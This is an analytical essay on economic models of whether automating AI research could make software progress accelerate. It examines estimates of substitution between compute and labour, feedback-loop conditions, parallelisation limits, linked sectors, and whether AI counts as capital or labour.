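With the same data, the estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that laboratories need labour and near-frontier experiments in fixed proportions.

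One dataset can give both answers. As a simplified example, suppose that a laboratory's wages and staff stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and both experimental compute and the largest training run grow 100-fold. Compute per employee rises 100-fold when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. Since 10² = 100, the elasticity is 2. But a full-size experiment now needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

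### What the elasticity means for an explosion

In Whitfill and Wu's model, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where F is the research effort that the CES function gives for a combination of compute and labour, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further one percent improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Once AI can do all the work of human researchers, labour grows with A, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Software then improves explosively under these conditions:

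| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | Example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1, as with raw compute | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so an explosion occurs |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − α) × λ > 1 | 0.9, so it does not |
| Below 1, as with near-frontier experiments | φ > 1 | 0.5, so it does not |

The values in the last column are only illustrative, but they show how the division of inputs can determine the forecast. If the elasticity is below 1, the fixed input limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible because, if that were true, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves.

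Research could still accelerate greatly even if this condition is not met. The condition concerns what happens as labour grows without limit, and an elasticity of 0.83 does not meet it unless φ exceeds 1. But with equal weights, more labour could still make research almost 32 times as fast before compute prevented any further speedup. With an elasticity near zero, labour alone could accelerate research very little.

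### Why the estimate for experiments is weak

Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experimental compute, so they relied on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four laboratories in every year. E is therefore always T ÷ 3, so N is always x ÷ 3. The number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, although the regression is meant to measure how laboratories adjust it. They acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

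Training compute is also on both sides of the regression, because ln T is one of the variables on the right and, with E equal to T ÷ 3, the left side is ln T − ln 3 − ln H. Using −ln H alone on the left would give exactly the same estimate of σ, since removing ln T from the left side of a linear regression changes only the coefficient of ln T on the right. So the figure of −0.10 means only that, at a given level of training compute, laboratories had about 0.1% more staff when relative wages were 1% higher. It contains no information about how many experiments they ran. The regression explains 98% of the variation, but some of this fit is automatic because ln T is on both sides.

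This problem also affects Whitfill and Wu's argument for preferring near-frontier experiments. They point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, but it changes σ from 2.58 to −0.10. Since they calculated experimental compute from training compute, that could happen even if raw compute were the right input.

The estimate for raw compute is not secure either. It uses the same imputed figures, so it really measures how final training runs grew relative to staff. Laboratories enlarged those runs for other reasons than falling prices, such as the discovery of scaling laws, and the regression may attribute the whole trend to prices. Whitfill and Wu ran several checks:

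| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but with different compute prices the estimate for raw compute falls below 1. Its standard error is 0.10, so the inputs could be weak complements or weak substitutes. The values for near-frontier experiments are consistently low, but this is little reassurance because every row that keeps the constant ratio has the same flaw.

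### Is a third the right ratio?

Epoch AI's figures suggest that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final training runs and $0.5 billion on the final runs. This ratio of nine to one is 27 times Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three. The ratio is about seven to one at Z.ai and three to one at MiniMax.

Much of the gap comes from definitions. OpenAI's reported training spending of $3 billion was about six times Epoch AI's estimate for the final runs of released models, so it probably included much preparatory work. But Whitfill and Wu apply the ratio to the training compute of published models, which covers only final runs. Other R&D also includes non-experimental work, such as generating synthetic data. Epoch AI's figures measure spending, whereas Whitfill and Wu need the number of arithmetic operations. As Denain and Wu explain, experiments tend to use chips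 less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments were half as efficient, nine times the spending would buy only 4.5 times the operations.

A ratio that is wrong by the same factor in every year would not affect σ, because the constant would absorb the error, but a ratio that changes over time would affect it. In the simplified example, suppose that experimental compute had grown only 20-fold while the largest training run grew 100-fold. The elasticity would be 1.3 with raw compute and 0.7 with near-frontier experiments, instead of 2 and 0. The two definitions would still lead to different conclusions about whether the inputs are substitutes, but the estimates would be much closer together.

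Evidence suggests that the ratio of research compute to frontier training compute changes over time. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The ratio may have fallen over the previous decade, if Davidson is right that near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Yearly records of each laboratory's spending on experiments would therefore be more useful for settling the question than a more elaborate regression.

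### Dividing the labour

Whitfill and Wu's measure of labour is also coarse. Their headcounts include everyone a laboratory employs, including product and operations staff. Headcount would still track the growth of research labour if researchers stayed a constant share of staff, but OpenAI was a small nonprofit in 2016 and sold a widely used product by 2024. If other staff grew faster than researchers, the headcount overstates the growth of research labour. The term "researcher" can itself be broad. In its figures on AI assistance, OpenAI applies it to anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

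Dividing labour by task is more useful for judging what AI adds. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort research work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. In January 2026, its coding agents (AI models that write and run code with some independence) mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they also monitored runs and fixed technical problems much more than before, but high-level planning still made up very little of their output.

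Adding agents' work to people's can overstate how much agents speed up research. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, so adding the two gives about four times as much labour as people alone provided. But suppose that research needs equal amounts of coding and judgement, that people used to divide their time equally between them, and that agents can only code. If agents took over all the coding, people could spend the whole day on judgement. The amount of judgement would double, so research would go at most twice as fast, however many more agents were added.

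OpenAI's figures on experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's compute had also grown considerably, which could explain the increase. People also still contribute to much of the agents' work. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

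The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, models coding separately from research judgement, which it calls "research taste". Good judgement helps a laboratory choose better experiments and so get more progress from the same compute. Davidson points out that economists' estimates of the exponent do not capture this, because they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.

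Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a laboratory's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. In the CES table, a six-fold gain requires 100 times as much labour if the exponent is −0.2, and no amount of labour is enough if it is −0.4. A forecaster who accepts the survey's estimate therefore can't treat a better researcher as equivalent to a modest number of ordinary ones.

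Where judgement enters the formula also affects the ceiling. If judgement counts as more labour inside the CES function, the ceiling with an exponent of −0.2 stays at 32. If it multiplies the whole function, a six-fold improvement raises the ceiling to 192, and AI with better judgement than any person could raise it further. Eight guesses are weak evidence for the size of the effect. Researchers may also need experimental results to develop good judgement, in which case a shortage of compute would limit judgement too.

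### Research in parallel

More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful work at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models leave out this limit. The models allow for diminishing returns, as Whitfill and Wu do with λ, but progress can still become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. With a λ of 0.5, for example, every hundred-fold increase in research effort makes progress ten times as fast.

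Trammell considers this implausible. However many of today's engineers worked on a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing and testing. He therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results:

effective research inputs = min(raw research inputs, parallelisation technology)

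If raw inputs grow 10,000-fold but parallelisation technology only 100-fold, a λ of 0.5 gives ten-fold faster progress instead of 100-fold.

Parallel work in AI research is limited because some steps must wait for earlier ones, both within a training run and between experiments. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. AI systems doing research in parallel must also avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. This may be much easier for them than for people, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and records directly. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them might progress more slowly than two researchers who think differently.

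The outcome depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. If it keeps pace with research inputs, the standard forecast of an explosion is unchanged. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI research may advance faster than before without continuing to accelerate. Davidson hopes that AI researchers would reorganise their work within weeks, but Trammell regards better coordination as another research problem with its own limits.

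Trammell doesn't estimate the limit, and past data may not show it. He thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so the limit would seldom have mattered. Figures on the use of agents don't show it either. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, but its count of hours doesn't distinguish agents that repeat each other's work from agents that do something new.

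## Calculating whether AI research can accelerate itself

The conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model apply once AI can do all the work of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could accelerate itself earlier, while people still do much of the research. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and avoid the more common term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it to mean different things. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without any human help.

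Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for AI research to accelerate itself. Their result depends on three numbers, each of which depends on how forecasters group the inputs.

### The feedback loop

The model starts from a standard equation for research on any technology, which has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

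Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort, and the exponent 1 − β replaces φ. Growth accelerates with fixed research effort only if this exponent is above 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found exponents well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers.

AI adds another route. Better software makes models more capable, and more capable models speed up the research that improves software. The strength of this core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if one percent better software raises capability by 2%, and one percent more capability speeds up research by 0.4%, then one percent better software speeds up research by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8%. The two routes add up, so software progress accelerates if

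(1 − β) + core loop > 1

With an exponent of 0.3, the total in the example is 1.1. Progress accelerates, although neither route would be strong enough alone.

The elasticities can change over time. If experiments or human judgement become scarce, improving the models speeds up research less. The condition therefore describes the present and does not show how long an acceleration would last.

To apply the formula to data, Cunningham and colleagues treat R as an aggregate of human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute. This lets them use the record of research done mainly by people to predict the effect of research done by AI. The aggregation is exact only if the trade-offs among the three inputs do not depend on existing software. They may depend on it, because better software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, which could make chips more valuable relative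 to researchers.

With this aggregate, the core loop has an additional step, from capability to research effort and from there to software. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides of the condition and dividing by β gives

(λ ÷ β) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

The first term, λ ÷ β, is the return to research.

### The published calibration

Growth rates are enough to estimate the return to research if software improves at a steady rate. In that case, the gain from growing research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding improvements:

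λ × growth of research effort = β × growth of software

The return, λ ÷ β, is therefore the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' estimate that software improves three-fold a year. They note that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to three-fold a year and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and they use three-fold for both measures of research effort. On a logarithmic scale, the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

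We don't know how research spending is split between staff and compute, but this matters little here because the two have grown at similar rates. If staff only doubled each year and made up a third of research costs, while compute grew 3.3-fold a year and made up the rest, the return would be 1.07. The grouping would matter much more if one input grew far faster than the others.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI. Across models, each log unit of training compute (a 2.7-fold increase) is associated with about 6.5 more points. They assume that a log unit of software progress has the same effect. The condition then becomes

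1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

so one more ECI point must raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. The scale of the index doesn't affect the conclusion. If the ECI awarded twice as many points for the same progress, each point would need to bring only half the gain.

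The only evidence on the actual gain is indirect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Studies did not clearly show then that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A four-fold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which makes the product of the three terms 0.56.

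### What the 9% measures

Cunningham and colleagues think the four-fold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and the figure comes from the system card for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also describes staff productivity, whereas research effort includes experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4), or 3% per point. In a METR survey, technical workers reported smaller gains, of 1.4- to 2-fold.

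However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the condition depends on the current gain. Coding agents may have added little to research at first and much more later. In one comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. If the whole four-fold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, the gain was about 17% per point, which is enough to meet the condition.

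The table shows how much these interpretations of the evidence differ. The first row is from Cunningham and colleagues, and the others apply the same method to different assumptions.

| Reading of the evidence | Gain in research effort per ECI point |
|---|---|
| Research effort rose four-fold over 16 points | 9% |
| The same rise, but all during the last eight points | 17% |
| Labour became four times as productive and is a third of research | 3% |
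| Research effort rose 1.4- to 2-fold, as in METR's survey | 2–4% |

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking anyone about productivity. They assume AI research labour equals C^γ × K, where C is capability, K is inference compute, and γ measures how much more useful each unit of compute becomes as capability rises. The gain per point is then γ multiplied by inference's share of research spending. Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, but nobody outside the companies knows the spending share.

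If inference takes an assumed 10% of research spending, one ECI point would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. Even with the higher value of γ, inference would have to take about half of research spending for one point to add 15%. This method therefore makes self-sustaining acceleration look further away than the survey does. But the estimates of γ combine studies of different tasks and of models that predate coding agents, so they may miss much of the benefit of more capable models.

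### Changing the inputs

The calibration is also sensitive to the other two terms. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Only the results in the first row appear in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The last column shows how much research effort would have needed to rise over the 16 points to meet the condition.

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Rise needed over 16 points |
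|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| Software improves 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| Research inference takes 10% of spending and grows 10-fold a year | 0.9 | 17% | 15-fold |
| Both changes | 1.9 | 8% | 3.7-fold |
| Software raises capability half as much as compute does | 1.0 | 31% | 137-fold |

For the second row, the return is ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1, so the gain needed is 1 ÷ (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%. At that return, the reported four-fold rise is enough. The 10-fold rate is Ho's best guess for all stages of training, not just pretraining.

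In the third row, research effort grows by 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.22 log units a year instead of 1.10. Because it takes more effort to produce the same software progress, the return to research is lower and the gain needed rises to 17%. The 10% share and the 10-fold growth are assumptions made only to test the formula.

The last row allows for scale-dependent improvements, which the published calibration omits. If compute stays fixed, better software may raise capability by less than 6.5 points per log unit. If the increase is half as large, each point must produce twice the gain.

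Changing only the rate of software progress can also make the numbers inconsistent with each other. At 6.5 points per log unit, the earlier example's four-fold growth in training compute and three-fold software progress should raise the ECI by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI has measured. With 10-fold software progress, the ECI should rise by 24 points. Matching the measured 14 would require a response of only 3.8 points per log unit. The gain needed would then be 13% per point, and a four-fold rise would no longer be enough.

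The 10-fold rate does fit if training compute has hardly grown recently, as Ho's essay for Epoch AI suggests, because software alone would then add 15 points a year. But estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are too uncertain to show which of these explanations is right.

### The assumption of steady growth

To test whether progress will accelerate, the calibration assumes that it has grown steadily so far. This assumption is reasonable for past data if the growth rate was constant, but it can give the wrong answer once the use of AI in research begins to surge.

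Suppose the true return to research is 1, and software and research effort both grow three-fold a year. Growth in research effort then jumps to ten-fold a year because a company starts running many more agents. Software progress speeds up only gradually, as the extra effort accumulates. Just after the jump, a forecaster who divides the growth rate of software by that of research effort finds a return of ln 3 ÷ ln 10 = 0.48. The gain needed per ECI point appears to have doubled to 32%, even though the relationship between research and progress has not changed.

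A weakness of the 17% result is that it combines recent growth in inference with an estimate of software progress from 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues leave inference out of their growth rate partly for this reason. However, OpenAI reports that the share of research compute used for coding inference rose 100-fold, which suggests that research effort now grows much faster. A forecaster would need growth rates for software and research effort from the same period, and would have to allow for the delay between them.

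The 7% result is not a forecast either. It combines a judgement about recent progress in all training with a survey that probably overstates the benefit of AI. Even accurate numbers would show only whether progress is accelerating now, not how far it would go. A company could meet the condition this year but not next year if experiments became a bottleneck.

The calculation would be simpler if AI did all the research. Doubling software efficiency would then let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If research effort doubled too, the last two terms would multiply to 1, so only the return to research would matter. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains that growth is steady if each doubling of total research inputs doubles output once, and accelerates only if it doubles output more than once.

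Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the return on that effort is above 1 and progress would accelerate if AI automated the research. It measures research effort by the number of human researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also include compute. Ho notes that the estimates behind this result use three-fold software progress, so a 10-fold rate would raise the return further. But in the same estimates, some gains attributed to research may have come from growing training compute. Weighing both points, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before he studied the question, and gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

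### Narrow and broad capabilities

The calibration uses the ECI to measure the gains from better software and how useful an AI system is for research. A single score works for both only if all kinds of capability improve together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also consider a model with two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps to improve algorithms, while broad capability determines how useful AI is in the rest of the economy.

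The feedback loop involves only narrow capabilities. For example, AI could become much better at making training faster, and use that ability to improve training further, without becoming much better at running a business. In that case, the rest of the economy would accelerate only slightly, even though AI research met the condition.

Broad capability accelerates only if the strength of the loop, plus the change in how much software improvements help broad capability, exceeds 1. Suppose the loop's total strength is 1.2. Each one percent improvement in software then raises the growth rate of software by 0.2%. If the effect of software on broad capability falls by 0.3% at the same time, broad capability grows about 0.1% more slowly, even though software progress is accelerating.

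Narrow acceleration could happen if ordinary training is enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms but other skills need data that companies cannot easily collect. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind is more likely in the near term and would probably extend to other tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming. The boundary between the two kinds is therefore not sharp. A system that optimises benchmarks might also discover methods that help AI learn from fewer examples, which would improve many other skills.

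A forecaster who divides capability in this way needs separate measurements of each kind. If an index consists mainly of mathematics and coding tests, a rise in the index is weak evidence that broad capability has risen.

### Growth spurts

Software can also be too broad a category. AI may be good at improving some algorithms and poor at improving others. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the effect with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

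1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and A is overall efficiency. If AI improves only the second process, its cost shrinks towards zero, but the cost of the first remains.

Suppose that the processes cost the same at first and that each 1% gain in overall efficiency makes research on the second process 9% faster. Suppose also that its existing level has no other effect on the search for improvements. This example uses far stronger feedback than the calibration so that the pattern is easy to see.

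| Improvement in the second process | Overall efficiency | Second process's share of cost | Growth rate of overall efficiency, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 33% | 4.4 |
| 4-fold | 1.60 | 20% | 6.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 1% | 0.09 |

Overall progress first becomes almost seven times as fast, then falls to less than a tenth of its original rate. The second process keeps improving throughout, but it makes up so little of the total cost that further improvements hardly matter. Overall efficiency cannot double unless someone also improves the first process.

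A forecaster who measured only overall efficiency during the first part of the spurt would see strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. One who measured the two processes separately could see the slowdown coming, because the second process's share of the cost would already be falling. A spurt can also end because one kind of improvement reaches a limit. Gains from higher chip utilisation, for example, must eventually stop.

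AI will probably help most where changes are easy to test. An agent can quickly test whether a model runs faster, but testing a new network design may require a large training run. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, METR paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors continued to find improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on a task that people had already optimised heavily, so they don't show where progress would stall in other research. But they suggest that the gains from a company's first agents are a poor predictor of the gains from many more.

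### Loops through revenue, compute and data

The calibration treats compute as an outside input and holds it fixed. In practice, better models bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to train still better models. A forecaster who includes this feedback treats compute as partly a product of AI progress.

Cunningham and colleagues add three kinds of loop together:

- the core loop from software to capability and back to software;
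- a loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data;
- a loop in which revenue pays for the experimental and inference compute that researchers use.

Progress accelerates if the sum is greater than 1. The loop through training compute works without better algorithms, since a company could in principle accelerate progress just by selling better models and buying more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate this larger model, but we can roughly calculate how much the additional loops could matter. AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, while the ECI has risen by 14 points a year. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each ECI point raised revenue by about 8%. Suppose companies also increase their purchases of training compute in proportion to revenue. At 6.5 ECI points per log unit of compute, this loop has a strength of about 0.51. Adding the core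 loop of 0.56 gives 1.07, which is just enough for acceleration.

If compute also accounts for two-thirds of research costs, the loop through research compute adds another 0.34, for a total of 1.4. But if better models caused only half of revenue growth, the total would be just under 1, before counting any effect of data. The answer therefore depends heavily on why customers spend more, which revenue figures alone cannot show.

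These loops are slower than the core loop because companies need time to build data centres and chip factories. Many AI companies also spend investors' money rather than their own revenue, so their compute can grow much faster than sales for a while and then stop growing when funding runs out. Construction can also meet local opposition, which led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

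Data forms a similar loop. More customers produce more records of how people use AI, which companies can use for training. The loop's strength depends on how much those records improve the next model, and there is no good estimate of this. The loop may be weak if the records mostly repeat what the model can already do.

### Linked sectors

When there are several feedback loops, measuring each sector separately can give the wrong answer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. The sectors are software, hardware and general technology, which covers progress in the rest of the economy and can also supply better tools for research. In the model, growth becomes explosive when the feedback among these sectors and the research spending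 that a growing economy can fund together outweigh the rising difficulty of new discoveries.

The table is a feedback matrix for a simplified example with two sectors. Each entry is the effect of better technology in one sector on the pace of discovery in that sector or the other.

| One percent better | Software discovery speeds up by | Hardware discovery speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
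| Hardware | 0.4% | 0.7% |

If hardware stayed fixed, software progress would slow down, because 1% better software speeds up discovery by only 0.7%. Hardware progress would slow down in the same way if software stayed fixed. But when both improve by 1%, discovery in each sector speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1%, so both accelerate.

The two effects can simply be added here because the sectors are identical. For unequal sectors, economists use the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. If one finds the mix of improvements that the matrix reproduces in the same proportions, the dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which that mix grows. In the example it is 1.1, and growth accelerates whenever it is above 1. For two sectors that would not accelerate alone, Cunningham and colleagues show that this is the same as

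(1 − software's own effect) × (1 − hardware's own effect) < product of the two links

The left side measures how far the sectors are from accelerating by themselves. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the product of the links is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

| Change to the example | Left side | Product of links | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Better software does not help hardware research | 0.09 | 0 | No |
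| Hardware's own effect falls from 0.7 to 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | No |

Two sectors form a feedback loop only if progress in each speeds up work in the other. Better chips can make software research faster, for example, but better software must also speed up work on chips.

The example also shows that dividing an input can make a forecast worse. A forecaster who studied software and hardware separately, and ignored the links between them, would conclude that progress in each must slow down. Someone who treated them as a single technology would see the combined effect of 1.1 and reach the right conclusion. Finer categories improve the forecast here only if the forecaster also measures how they affect each other.

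Cunningham and colleagues find the same thing within software. When they separate training efficiency from the efficiency of running models, an additional loop appears. More capable models find ways to run AI with less compute, so a company can run more AI researchers on its existing chips, which then improve training. This loop can produce an acceleration that the core loop could not sustain alone. METR's NanoGPT experiment suggests that the loop is currently weak, since running agents for longer soon stopped helping.

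In Davidson and colleagues' simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a point at which the model's output becomes infinite, which means that growth would accelerate until some limit outside the model stopped it. The result is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding, which concerns research that AI has only partly automated. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when AI will achieve it.

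Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if AI takes over more tasks quickly enough. The CES formula gives some idea of why. If automation reduced the fixed input's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the ceiling calculated earlier would rise from 32 to 100,000. But automation may be slowest for exactly the tasks that cause the bottleneck, and past trends in software and hardware do not show how soon AI could do them.

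In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models of this kind suggest. He emphasises the generation time, which is the time needed to go around the feedback loop once. If each generation doubles capability and takes half as long as the last, starting at 12 months, capability in the model reaches infinity in two years. But if every generation takes at least one month, for instance because a training run cannot be shorter, capability is finite at every date. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger gain than the last, such as two-fold, then four-fold, then eight-fold.

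The six-year figure should therefore carry less weight than the finding that linked sectors can accelerate together. Ord's objection does not affect that finding, and an acceleration could be very large without approaching infinity.

Trammell's argument about parallel research concerns what forecasters can infer from past growth, so it affects both the sector model and the calibration. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, automating AI research will not cause an explosion with fixed inputs in Trammell's model either. If software has improved faster, the outcome still depends on whether laboratories can find useful work for a rapidly growing number of AI researchers. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT's training more efficient, for a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work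 on a problem before additional ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination can raise that number.

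## Choosing inputs for forecasts of the whole economy

Forecasts of economic growth usually have two inputs, capital and labour. Capital includes machines, buildings and software, and labour is the work that people do. AI does not fit easily into either category, because companies buy it and run it on chips, as they do with other software, but it can also do work that they would otherwise pay people to do.

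### Is AI capital or labour?

In American private business, capital has earned an average of 35% of income since 1950, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* With that share, a simple Cobb-Douglas function for the economy is

output = capital^0.35 × labour^0.65

Suppose AI makes up 2% of one of these groups and then grows 100-fold, while all other inputs stay fixed. The group grows to 0.98 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 times its original size. Output rises to 2.98^0.35 = 1.47 times its original level if AI counts as capital, and to 2.98^0.65 = 2.03 times if it counts as labour.

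Much of this gap arises because 2% of labour initially earns nearly twice as much as 2% of capital. If AI instead starts with 0.7% of all income under both labels, output grows 1.6-fold when AI is counted as labour and 1.47-fold when it is counted as capital. The label matters more once AI dominates its group. If AI input rises 10,000-fold from the same starting share, output reaches 21 times its original level with AI as labour and 6.4 times with AI as capital.

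Both calculations assume that AI can fully replace the other members of its group. If AI and human work are instead complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the labour input becomes

labour = 1 ÷ (0.98/human work + 0.02/AI)

A 100-fold rise in AI now increases the labour input by only 2% and output by 1.3%, and an unlimited amount of AI would add almost nothing more.

*Evolving the Productivity Equation*, by Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), proposes a third input called "digital labor" for the thinking that AI does on its own. They argue that AI is unlike other capital because companies can copy a model at almost no cost and because it can improve with use. Copying is cheap, but running each copy takes chips and electricity. The simplest way to add a third input is to give it a constant elasticity equal to its starting share of income. This fixes AI's share of income forever,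 so it rules out a future in which most of the income that workers earn today goes to AI.

| How AI enters the formula | Output after AI grows 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 2% of capital, replacing other capital | 1.47 times |
| 2% of labour, replacing human work | 2.03 times |
| 2% of labour, complementing human work | 1.01 times |
| Third input with an elasticity of 0.013 | 1.06 times |

The assumption about substitution therefore matters more here than the label. But the label also affects the result when other inputs can adjust. If AI counts as labour and businesses keep investing the same share of output, ordinary capital eventually grows in proportion to output, and output rises 2.98-fold. If AI counts as capital, the economy has 2.98 times as much capital but only 1.47 times as much output. Businesses would have to invest about twice the share of output to maintain that much capital, unless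 AI became cheaper.

### Dividing the economy into tasks

Many economists avoid the choice by dividing production into tasks that either people or machines can do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use whichever is cheaper. For example, if a worker earns $30 and completes ten units of a task an hour, each unit costs $3. A machine that rents for $10 an hour will replace the worker once it completes more than about 3.3 units an hour.

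In this model, a better computer raises the productivity of capital in the tasks that computers already do, and may be cheaper than a person in other tasks, so a forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance whether AI is capital or labour.

How inputs are divided also changes the account of past growth. When Jones and Tonetti use only two inputs, they find that labour became 2.3% more productive each year from 1950 to 2023, while capital became 1.0% less productive. In the task model, capital appears to have become less productive because, as machines took over more tasks, firms spread their capital over more of them and concentrated their workers on fewer. Within tasks, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

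How much of past growth came from automation depends on whether one counts only the switch to machines or also their later improvement. A firm switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth.

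These results depend on how the researchers listed the tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge which ones machines did in each decade, and they weighted every task equally. If machines go from doing 70 tasks to 80 on a list of 100, they take over a third of the 30 that people still did. If the list had split one of the remaining 20 tasks, such as nursing, into 21 smaller ones, machines would have taken over only a fifth (10 of 50). This matters because when Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

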